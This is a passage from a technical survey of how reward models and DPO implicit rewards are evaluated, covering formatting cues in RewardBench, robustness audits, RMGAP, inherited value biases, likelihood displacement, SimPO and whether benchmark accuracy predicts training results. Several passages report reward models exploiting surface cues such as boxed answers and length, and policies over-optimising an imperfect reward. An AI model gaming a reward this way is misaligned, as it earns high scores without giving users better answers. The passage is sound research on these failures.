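The format swap exposes an accidental cue in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where every correct solution puts the final answer in a LaTeX box and every wrong one puts it under an "Answer" heading. Skywork's model evidently relied on this difference, and InternLM's did not. The cue may also have helped implicit rewards, because the formatting tokens enter the log ratio directly. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, implicit rewards trained on chat data scored 14 points higher on these pairs than on another set of mathematics problems. Rescoring the pairs with the formats swapped would show how much of that lead came from the formatting.

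Wu and colleagues tested seven explicit reward models and three language models that compare answers directly, but no DPO models. The closest evidence on implicit rewards is Razin and colleagues' rewording test, in which explicit and implicit rewards each lost about 7 points.

Changes to the input also reordered the leaderboard. The explicit model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

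As a remedy, Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give an answer and its paraphrase similar scores by adding to the loss a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the two rewards. On Chat Hard, this cut the average drop in accuracy between original and altered pairs from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points. However, about half of that improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, while accuracy on the altered pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses reWordBench to compare further training methods of this kind.

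### Loss of confidence under small changes

*Reward Auditor* includes DPO models. It applies ten changes to pairs from RM-Bench, five to the prompts and five to the answers, and measures how far the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls. To test whether an effect could be due to chance, the method repeatedly flips the signs of randomly chosen falls in confidence and counts how often the resulting average is as large as the real one. It then corrects for the number of tests.

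On the chat pairs, only four of the 26 audited models showed no significant loss of confidence under any of the ten changes, including Tülu 2 DPO 13B. The other DPO model, SOLAR, had some of the largest losses. The table gives effect sizes for changes to the answers. Positive numbers mean lost confidence, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant loss.

| Change to the answers | Tülu 2 DPO 13B | SOLAR 10.7B | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B |
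|---|---|---|---|
| Longer version | 0.09 | 0.77* | −0.20 |
| Markdown formatting | 0.08 | 0.91* | −0.11 |
| Synonyms | −0.05 | 0.27* | 0.35* |
| Translation | −0.08 | 0.46* | 0.44* |
| Translation with Markdown | 0.01 | 0.70* | 0.08 |

None of the three lost significant confidence when only the prompt changed. SOLAR did best on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, yet its confidence depends heavily on length and formatting. Two DPO models were at opposite ends of the range, so the audit gives no reason to think implicit rewards as a group are more or less stable than explicit ones.

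A scorer can pass this test without being accurate. If it guessed, its average confidence in the correct answer would be about 50% before and after any change, so it would show no drop. This casts doubt on the paper's conclusion that reward models are robust in mathematics and code. The 20 best models on RM-Bench scored only 50 to 59% on code, so their confidence had little room to fall.

The choice of pairs matters too. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 was another of the four models that passed the chat audit. In reWordBench, paraphrasing lowered its accuracy from 83% to 68%, and random letter substitutions lowered it to 64%.

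### When the right answer depends on the user

RM-Bench treats style as a distraction, but users sometimes ask for a particular style. In Zhou and Li's RMGAP, style alone determines which answer is right. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Given all four answers, a model then wrote a new prompt to suit each one. For a task about armed robbery, the prompt for a terse, formal answer asks for a precise definition for legal documents, and the prompt for a long, casual one asks for an explanation that will hold teenagers' attention at a safety workshop.

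Each prompt has two paraphrases, for a total of 12 prompts per task. Models checked the quality of the answers and how well each prompt fitted its answer, and people inspected a random 20% of the tasks.

Each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. Guessing therefore scores 50% on pairs and 25% on best-of-N accuracy, which requires the right answer to beat all three others.

| Model | Reward | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy (N = 4) |
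|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | explicit | 62.7% | 39.3% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | implicit | 55.4% | 31.1% |
| Zephyr 7B beta | implicit | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | explicit | 50.0% | 25.2% |

The two Tülu models share a base model, so the 7-point gap between them is better evidence of how the kind of reward affects scores than the 15-point gap between Tülu's implicit reward and Skywork's model. But an explicit reward doesn't guarantee a high score, since RM-Mistral-7B, which scored 79.3% on RewardBench, does no better than chance here.

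A fixed preference among answers cannot raise a model's score on RMGAP. Each of the four answers is right for a different one of the four tailored prompts. A scorer that ignores the prompt and always ranks the answers in the same order therefore gets each pair right for one prompt and wrong for another, and its top-ranked answer is right for only one prompt in four. Its accuracy is exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on best-of-N.

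Zhou and Li also measured how often a model ranks all four answers identically for all three phrasings of a prompt. Random rankings would agree about 0.2% of the time. The two implicit rewards were consistent 58.8% and 55.9% of the time, close to the 58.0% of Skywork's model. Combined with their low accuracy, this consistency suggests that the implicit rewards have fairly stable preferences that depend only weakly on what the user asks for.

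Subtracting the reference model may be one cause. A model trained to follow instructions already gives formal language a higher probability in a legal document. If DPO changes that probability little, most of it cancels out of the log ratio. Another result from RMGAP fits this explanation. A method called EndoRM scores answers by a language model's own token probabilities, without a reference, and gives almost 90% of the weight to the first 30 tokens. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it reached 61.3% on pairs, about 6 points above Tülu's implicit reward. Because the two methods used different language models, a fair test would score the same pairs with Tülu's policy alone.

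Models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and all of them are in English. Rankings might differ for requests that real users wrote.

### Values from the base model

Some preferences come from pretraining rather than from the prompt or the preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading explicit reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work with the same method had compared two models that the same developer trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest rewards to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

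To measure the difference, the team used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (achieving individual goals) or communion (forming and keeping relationships). On 27 positively worded prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed on 27 prompts about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

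Christian and colleagues traced the difference to the language models underneath by treating one as the policy and the other as the reference. The log ratio of their probabilities is then an implicit reward: the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. In its raw form, the ratio gives extreme scores to tokens that neither model would ever write. If one model gives a token a probability of 10⁻¹² and the other 10⁻⁸, the log ratio is 9.2. For a token that goes from 10% to 50%, it is only 1.6. The team therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

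score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

Here p is the token's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. The rare token now scores almost zero and the common one scores 0.48. The weighting can change the order of the answers, so this score is not the implicit reward that preference benchmarks normally use. To test the score, the team trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words about authority. The score recovered those words better than the alternatives did.

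For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest among more than 85,000 tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a Markdown symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models that the team compared, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The difference between agency and communion also appeared in the pretrained versions of the two small models, so instruction tuning did not create it.

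The team then trained explicit reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third or so of training. About 100,000 pairs from a different dataset largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but models based on Qwen still differed from both. A substantial gap also remained between two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text.

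Christian and colleagues note that pretraining uses vastly more data than preference training, but they leave the exact mechanism open. One possible reason is that the loss function rewards a model only for ranking the training pairs correctly, and updates the model less as the margins grow. If few pairs bear on whether love matters more than freedom, the loss doesn't force models with different starting points to agree on it.

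Scoring a DPO model against its true reference largely cancels an inherited preference out of the implicit reward, even if the policy still writes "Freedom" far more often than "Love". With the wrong reference model, the score also reflects the difference in values between the two models.

### Defects of the reward, the benchmark or the question

A wrong solution to a mathematics problem is wrong for every user, so a reward that favours it for its headings is defective. But style is not always the whole problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately, yet Liu and colleagues found that its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and code, so those scores could not reliably identify the right answers.

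In chat, reward models may favour detailed wrong answers partly because of their training labels. RM-Bench's concise chat answers average 40 tokens, and its detailed wrong ones average about 400. A user might prefer the longer answer without noticing its one factual error, and preference data would record that choice. A reward model that favours detail may therefore be predicting its training labels accurately, but RM-Bench marks its choice as wrong because the benchmark's labels depend on correctness.

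The boxed answers in RewardBench's mathematics pairs are a defect of the benchmark because they let a model score well without checking the solution. Whether the "# bad" comments are also a defect is more debatable. They do not affect how a program runs, but a reviewer who cares about readable code could reasonably object to a working program with a "# bad" comment on every line.

RMGAP is consistent with the assumption that every pair has one correct order, provided that its tailored prompts make the user's wishes clear. The Bradley-Terry reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so it can favour a formal definition for a lawyer and a casual one for teenagers. A low score on such prompts is therefore a failure of the reward. The assumption fails when the prompt is only "define armed robbery" and users want different things. Annotators will then disagree, and no single ranking can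 satisfy them all.

There is no correct way to rank "Love" and "Freedom", even for a single well-specified prompt, so reward accuracy cannot measure a bias between them. A better measure is the size of the gap between their rewards, as in the Ties domain of RewardBench 2, which penalises large gaps between equally good answers. Extending that test to values would require people to agree on which values a reward model should treat as equal.

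## Why a correct implicit reward does not mean the better answer is more likely

A policy can rank a pair correctly by implicit reward and still be more likely to write the rejected answer. This happened in the worked example of scoring, where training only cut the rejected answer's lead in log probability from 28 nats to 25. (A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so a lead of 1 nat makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely.) The pair therefore counts as wrong for likelihood ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen answer the higher probability.

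### Which accuracy matters more

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, consider likelihood ranking accuracy more important in practice. Users receive answers sampled from the policy alone, without the reference model. If the policy gives a bad answer more probability than a good one, users will see the bad one more often, however much training has narrowed the gap.

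There is also a good case for reward accuracy. It isolates what the model learned from preference training, and it tests the score that developers use when they label new data with an implicit reward. The probability of a whole answer also depends heavily on its length. In the worked example, the policy gives the chosen answer a probability of e⁻¹²⁰ and the rejected one e⁻⁹⁵, so it will almost never write either one word for word. Whether users see good or bad answers depends on the total probability of each kind, and knowing which of two particular texts is more probable is weak evidence about those totals.

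In an extreme pair from Anthropic's preference data, the chosen answer to the last message of a conversation about private internet connections is a long paragraph of advice, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference model, a version of Pythia 2.8B, gave the short reply a log-probability 458 nats higher. Even after training, no sensible policy would reverse this order, because it would have to make this exact paragraph more probable than a stock phrase.

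Chen, Malladi and colleagues therefore also report a length-normalised version, which divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. If the chosen answer in the worked example has 150 tokens and the rejected one 60, the averages are −0.80 and −1.58, so the chosen answer ranks higher. But they note that nobody knows how to sample from length-normalised probabilities, so this version is not directly tied to what the policy writes. They use likelihood ranking accuracy to study how training works and do not recommend it as a measure of a model's quality.

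### Likelihood rankings in 2024

The team tested open models with up to 7 billion parameters on six preference datasets. Most preference-tuned models scored below 60%. The main exception was on a synthetic dataset, where length-normalised scores reached about 94%. Even GPT-2, which had no preference training, scored 81.5% on that dataset.

The results for two of the models include the version that DPO started from. The table shows their accuracies, in percent, on pairs from AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several human votes per pair. The "ideal" is the team's estimate of the accuracy that perfect training would achieve.

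| Model | Length-normalised: before DPO | After DPO | Median ideal | Unnormalised: before DPO | After DPO | Median ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 54.5 | 54.3 | 98 | 41.5 | 42.1 | 99 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 53.2 | 53.4 | 97 | 41.9 | 42.1 | 99 |

DPO hardly changed the likelihood rankings. It did change the models' preferences, since the implicit reward of the same Tülu model scored 71.7% on RewardBench, although the pairs there are different. The unnormalised scores are below 50% probably because people tend to prefer longer answers, which have lower probabilities. Chen, Malladi and colleagues call the shortfall from the median ideal the alignment gap, and it ranged from 19 to 59 percentage points across four preference-tuned models.

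### The accuracy that perfect training would reach

The ideal is below 100% because the training objective also rewards staying close to the reference model. Let α be the share of people who prefer the chosen answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in true reward is log[α/(1−α)], and the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by the exponential of that difference divided by β:

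π_opt(y⁺|x) / π_opt(y⁻|x) = [ π_ref(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] × [ α / (1−α) ]^(1/β)

The idealised accuracy is the share of pairs for which the right-hand side is greater than one.

In the worked example, β is 0.1 and the chosen answer's log-likelihood starts 28 nats below the rejected answer's. If 90% of people prefer the chosen answer, perfect training closes 22 nats of that gap, so the rejected answer is still more likely. The objective's optimum makes the chosen answer more likely only if more than about 94% of people prefer it.

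The published ideals are probably too high. Four people voted on each pair, and the team treated a unanimous vote as 99.9% support. If true support were 80%, all four voters would still choose the same answer about 41% of the time. The ideals also depend on β, and the team tried values from 0.01 to 10. At β = 10, even 99.9% support only doubles the odds, so the unnormalised ideal should stay close to the reference model's 42%. The lowest ideal listed for Zephyr is 90%, which fits a β of around 0.1 or less much better. But no plausible correction would bring an ideal of 99% down to 42%.

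### How far the loss has to fall

Theorem 4.1 in the same paper gives the exact point at which the likelihood order changes. Let c be the reference model's lead for the rejected answer:

c = log[ π_ref(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ]

The policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if its DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). This follows from the reward margin, which equals β times the sum of c and the policy's own lead for the chosen answer. When the policy gives both answers the same probability, the margin is βc.

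For the worked example, c is 28 and βc is 2.8:

| Policy's lead for the rejected answer | Reward margin | DPO loss | Weight of the pair in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nats (start of training) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 25 nats (the worked example) | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 14 nats | 1.4 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0 nats (the order changes) | 2.8 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The implicit reward is correct from the first small step, but the better answer becomes more likely only after the loss has fallen more than 90% of the way to zero. As the loss falls, the pair has less and less influence on training, as the last column shows. With a smaller β, the order changes at a higher loss (0.56 at β = 0.01), but the policy still has to close the same 28-nat gap.

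Training usually stops well before it makes the better answer more likely in most of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's data and followed 1,000 of the training pairs. When the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs. It mostly widened the reward margin on pairs already in the right order. More training corrected more pairs, but by then the model was overfitting. Experiments with GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B supported the same conclusion. All the experiments used the same dataset, which has large differences in answer length, so other data might give a higher rate of correction.

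### Both answers can lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the reward margin. In the worked example, log ratios of −3 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one would give the same margin as log ratios of 6 and 3. With the first pair, however, the chosen answer would be 20 times less likely than before training.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for when the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls along with the loss. Because probabilities sum to one, other texts must become more likely. The displacement is benign if those texts are as good as the chosen answer, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

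DPO gives little control over which answers gain probability. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that answers absent from the training data receive no preference signal. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) constructs a case, similar to Song and colleagues' three-answer example, in which the DPO objective improves while the policy ends up writing mostly the worst answer.

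Razin, Malladi and colleagues found displacement in a very simple setting. They asked models whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. These are some of the results, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Largest fall in the preferred word's probability | Some of the words that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 99% to 3% | other spellings of "yes" |
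| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 98% to 39% | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 85% to 1% | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 65% to 44% | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

The first row is harmless, since a different spelling of "yes" means the same thing. In the other three rows, training a model to prefer one of two similar words raised the probability of words with the opposite meaning.

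This can happen because the model scores each word by applying that word's weights to its internal representation, and words with related meanings tend to have similar weights. In a simplified example, each word has only one weight: +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the representation in the direction of the difference between their weights, −1 − (−2) = +1. This changes the raw score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −2 and "Yes" by +1. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. The same thing can happen in real models, which have thousands of weights per word, when the two words share most of what distinguishes them from their opposite.

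This could not happen in the earlier analysis of "yes" and "certainly", which held the internal representation fixed.

### Which pairs cause the fall

For longer answers, Razin, Malladi and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of the model's internal representations at each token position of the chosen and rejected answers. The score is

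⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

where the second term is the squared length of H⁺. A higher score means that the two answers are more alike to the model.

To test the measure, they sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES score, took five groups of 512 pairs from across the range, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, though in the groups with low scores the chosen answers gained probability. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

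### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The same team tested how displacement affects safety-trained models. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, and had Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each write two answers per prompt. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. The team preferred refusals to other answers and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same type. Both models already refused most of the requests, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

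DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but it lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rate fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Most of these pairs had one refusal and one harmful reply. Training on them raised the refusal rates. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen answers, also prevented the drop but increased refusals less than filtering did.

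A preference benchmark can miss this failure if it pairs refusals only with other refusals, because a policy could rank every pair correctly by implicit reward while refusals as a group lose probability to harmful replies. Pairs of a refusal and a harmful reply, like those in RewardBench, are more suitable, because if the harmful reply gains probability while the refusal loses it, the harmful reply gets the higher implicit reward. But these pairs test only the harmful replies in the benchmark, and the probability may have gone to other harmful replies.

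### Using likelihood as the reward

One response is to train on the quantity that matters for writing. *SimPO* drops the reference model and defines the reward as β times the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Its loss also includes a target margin γ, by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's:

−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. With the lengths assumed earlier and β = 2, the rewards in the worked example are −1.60 and −3.17. The difference of 1.57 is slightly below the target of 1.6 that the SimPO team used for one of its Mistral models.

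Under SimPO's definition of the reward, reward accuracy and length-normalised likelihood ranking accuracy are the same number. They differ widely under DPO. The SimPO paper reports that, after DPO training on UltraFeedback, almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had a lower average log-probability for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also describes this mismatch as common in DPO. SimPO removes the mismatch only for average log-probability. The probability of sampling a full answer is the product of its token probabilities, with no length normalisation, so a correct SimPO ranking does not guarantee that the policy is more likely to generate the chosen answer than the rejected one.

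In the original experiments, SimPO produced better chat models than DPO. With Mistral 7B, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.5%, against 15.1% for DPO. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, it was 44.7% against 40.3%. SimPO training took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory, although DPO can match the memory saving by running the reference model separately. Without averaging over tokens, the SimPO-trained Mistral model's win rate fell to 11.9% and the model wrote long, repetitive text.

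SimPO doesn't penalize a model for moving away from the reference model. Its developers saw no collapse with well-chosen settings but acknowledged that one could occur. Math scores fell in some cases. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B Instruct dropped from 40.5% to 35.3% after SimPO, compared with 40.3% after DPO. SimPO doesn't prevent displacement either, because its loss also depends only on the difference between the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Raising the target margin γ increased reward accuracy but lowered the average log-probability of the chosen answers.

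Later developers have often kept the reference model and adopted only the averaging over response length. For *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI compared the methods on its own data. Two SimPO runs had average scores of 51.8 and 52.9, ordinary DPO had 55.2, and only length-normalised DPO improved on the model it started from. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report of a small language model, describes the same choice. The averaged log ratio still measures a change from the reference model, so it can favour the better answer even when the worse answer is more likely under the trained model.

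### Tests on newer models

Recent experiments still show displacement, in which chosen answers lose probability during training. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the log-probability of chosen answers under DPO rises slowly and then declines. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process images and text, where the reward of chosen answers falls markedly after about 1,000 steps. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) found that when DPO trains a model on reasoning problems, the chosen reward stops growing while the rejected reward falls sharply. This matters more in reasoning than in chat, because making one wrong solution less likely does not make the right one more likely. In September 2026, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* still called displacement a critical issue, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026)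 looks for loss functions that avoid it.

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that preference training also makes human-written responses less likely, even when people supplied both the answers and the preferences. This need not be a fault in an assistant, since people may want different answers from an AI than they would give themselves.

DPO often improves what a model writes, which is puzzling if chosen answers become less likely. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and examined the log ratio of every token. Most were between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in an answer was typically around −10, meaning that token had become about 22,000 times less likely. A few such tokens can account for much of the fall in a whole answer's probability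 while the model's behaviour at most other positions changes little.

An early word can determine whether the rest of the answer is a refusal or a set of instructions, but the implicit reward gives every token equal weight. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) identifies this equal weighting as one reason why a larger reward margin may not lead to better text.

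Im and colleagues also compared ways of preventing the fall. Their own method, N-DPO, averages over tokens and penalises changes in the combined probability of the two answers. DPO+SFT adds a supervised term for the chosen answer, and DPOP adds a penalty when the chosen answer's probability drops below its starting value. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the results in percent were:

| Method | Reward accuracy: UltraFeedback | Reward accuracy: Anthropic | Reward accuracy: HelpSteer2 | Length-adjusted win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
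|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.7 | 59.6 | 68.2 | 21.7 |
| N-DPO | 77.2 | 58.7 | 75.0 | 25.0 |
| SimPO | 76.2 | 57.0 | 67.2 | 26.7 |
| DPO+SFT | 37.7 | 46.9 | 32.0 | 4.1 |
| DPOP | 61.9 | 59.3 | 55.2 | 15.9 |

The three training runs that averaged or summed log-probabilities without raising the chosen answer's probability all did better on UltraFeedback than the two that raised it. DPO+SFT left the model's win rate well below the 18.8% it had before training, which may mean the run failed. The accuracies also use length-normalised rewards, which ordinary DPO does not train. Still, with Mistral 7B too, DPO+SFT ranked only 53.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 80.7% for DPO. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) likewise concludes that DPOP has much the same limitations as DPO.

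Keeping the chosen answers' probability steady does not necessarily protect the rest of the model. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings, using length-normalised DPO with a supervised term. The average log ratio per token stayed near zero for chosen answers and fell to −14.2 for rejected ones, so more than 96% of the reward margin came from making rejected answers less likely. The margin was about 7 in the 4-bit format that Yuan used for training, but about 3 in the unquantised model.

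Yuan then tested three tasks with exact answers, repeating the training eight times. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points at extracting details from a filing, by 3.5 points at writing structured commands, and by 30 points at sorting questions into five categories, a task absent from the preference data. Yuan ran no comparison without the supervised term, so the experiment cannot show whether suppressing rejected answers caused these drops.

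## Whether benchmark accuracy predicts what training produces

High reward accuracy is a good sign that a reward will pick good answers from a set of candidates, but a weaker sign of how well a model trained on that reward will perform. Benchmark pairs usually contain answers from other models, so a more accurate implicit reward may not mean that the model's own answers are better. In an experiment that followed one model through DPO, ranking accuracy and answer quality rose together at first and then moved in opposite directions.

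### Ranking accuracy and a model's own answers

Chen, Malladi and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's preference data and saved the model at several points during training. They had each saved version answer prompts from the training data, and used GPT-4 to compare 500 of these answers with a baseline and give a win rate. They also recorded the likelihood ranking accuracy and how far the model's weights had moved from the reference model's.

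Early in training, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As the weights moved further from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, within a single pass through the data. Ordinary overfitting does not explain the drop in win rate, because the loss on held-out pairs was still falling.

The experiment tracked likelihood ranking accuracy and did not directly measure the accuracy of the implicit reward. But the loss on held-out pairs fell, which means the implicit reward's margins were improving overall while the model's answers were getting worse. Reward accuracy therefore probably held steady or rose as well.

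In a second experiment, the team changed how much the reference model counts in the loss:

−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) ) + γ log( π_ref(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) ] )

Setting γ, the weight on the reference model, to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and 0 removes the reference model. Across nine values of γ from 0 to 2, ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when the reference model had a strong influence. Chen, Malladi and colleagues suspect that a policy far from its reference model loses some of the writing ability it gained in pretraining.

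Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, found a similar split between offline methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed set of pairs, and online methods, which learn from answers that the policy generates during training. The offline policies were better at telling chosen answers from rejected ones but generated worse answers, so choosing between the policies by their accuracy on pairs would have favored the ones that generated worse answers.

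The fall in win rate resembles over-optimisation, which researchers first studied in RLHF. As a policy scores higher on an imperfect reward model, the true quality of its answers improves at first and then declines. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern. Quality declined as the policy moved away from the reference model, often before the first pass through the data ended.

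Reward accuracy is more useful for identifying training methods that have failed than for ranking the others. In Im and colleagues' comparison of five methods, the two with the lowest reward accuracy on UltraFeedback also had the lowest win rates, but the most accurate method did not have the highest win rate.

### Training a model on implicit rewards

After DPO, a model can write new answers for another round of training. Either its own implicit reward or a separate explicit reward model can label them. Lin and colleagues compared the two options with Gemma 2B. Both rewards came from training on UltraFeedback, and the prompts for the later rounds came from a different collection. The table shows length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, in percent:

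| Stage | Explicit labels | Implicit labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 5.88 | 5.88 |
| After DPO on UltraFeedback | 10.09 | 10.09 |
| After one further round | 13.56 | 11.02 |
| After two further rounds | 13.86 | 11.13 |

The explicit labels added 3.8 points to the DPO model's win rate and the implicit labels added 1.0, nearly all of it in the first round. One would expect this if implicit rewards are less accurate on unfamiliar prompts, but the test covers only one small model.

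Chen, Liu and colleagues obtained much larger gains from implicit rewards. They had Zephyr 7B beta and a DPO version of Llama 3 8B each write 16 answers to every prompt. The answers with the highest and lowest scores became the chosen and rejected answers for the next round. After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 12.7% to 20.7% for Zephyr and from 18.2% to 27.6% for Llama. With further DPO on the original pairs alone, Llama reached only 21.0% and Zephyr fell to 5.0%. The researchers saw no further improvement after three rounds.

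Much of this success depended on a correction for length. Without it, the answers with the highest implicit reward were on average 1,031 characters longer than those with the lowest. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted a fixed penalty for each character and chose its size so that the two groups had nearly the same average length. The table shows Zephyr after one round of training on the new pairs alone:

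| Penalty per character | Length-adjusted win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3% | 2,570 |
| 0.023 | 18.9% | 2,109 |
| 0.046 | 14.4% | 876 |

With no penalty, Zephyr gained only 0.6 points over its starting win rate. This is close to the 0.9 points that Gemma 2B gained in its first round with implicit labels, so length bias may explain much of the difference between the two studies. A preference for long answers hardly affects a benchmark score if the chosen and rejected answers are about equally long, as they are in much of RewardBench.

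Chen, Liu and colleagues also checked the labels against GPT-4o's judgments on 500 pairs of Zephyr's answers. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs. An explicit reward model trained from the same starting model on the same data agreed on 62.4%, and another explicit model trained on 555,000 pairs agreed on 65.6%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the implicit reward's lead over the second explicit model could be due to chance.

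This reverses the usual order, possibly because of the choice of prompts. Zephyr answered prompts from UltraFeedback, which both it and the first explicit model had seen in training, while Lin and colleagues used new prompts. Chen, Liu and colleagues conclude that an implicit reward has an advantage in judging its own model's answers, but this comparison measured agreement with GPT-4o, not the quality of a policy trained on each set of labels.

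### How closely accuracy tracks the results

The most direct way to test a benchmark is to use many reward models for the same task and see whether the more accurate ones give better results. Frick et al. and Malik et al. did this for their own benchmarks, and Wen, Lou et al. (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, did it for RewardBench in a simulation. All three teams used explicit reward models, so their findings apply to implicit rewards only by analogy.

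| Study | Reward models | Use of the reward | Measure of success | Pearson correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | labelling pairs for DPO | votes on Chatbot Arena | 0.77 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | choosing the best of 16 answers | seven standard tests | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | choosing the best of several answers | simulated true reward | 0.75 |
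| Wen and colleagues | 10 | reinforcement learning (PPO) | simulated true reward | 0.64 |

Frick and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer each reward model scored highest became the chosen answer, and another of the 16, picked at random, became the rejected one. DPO on these pairs produced nine models. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the models without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

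| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's correctness pairs | Arena score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (the original Llama model) | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
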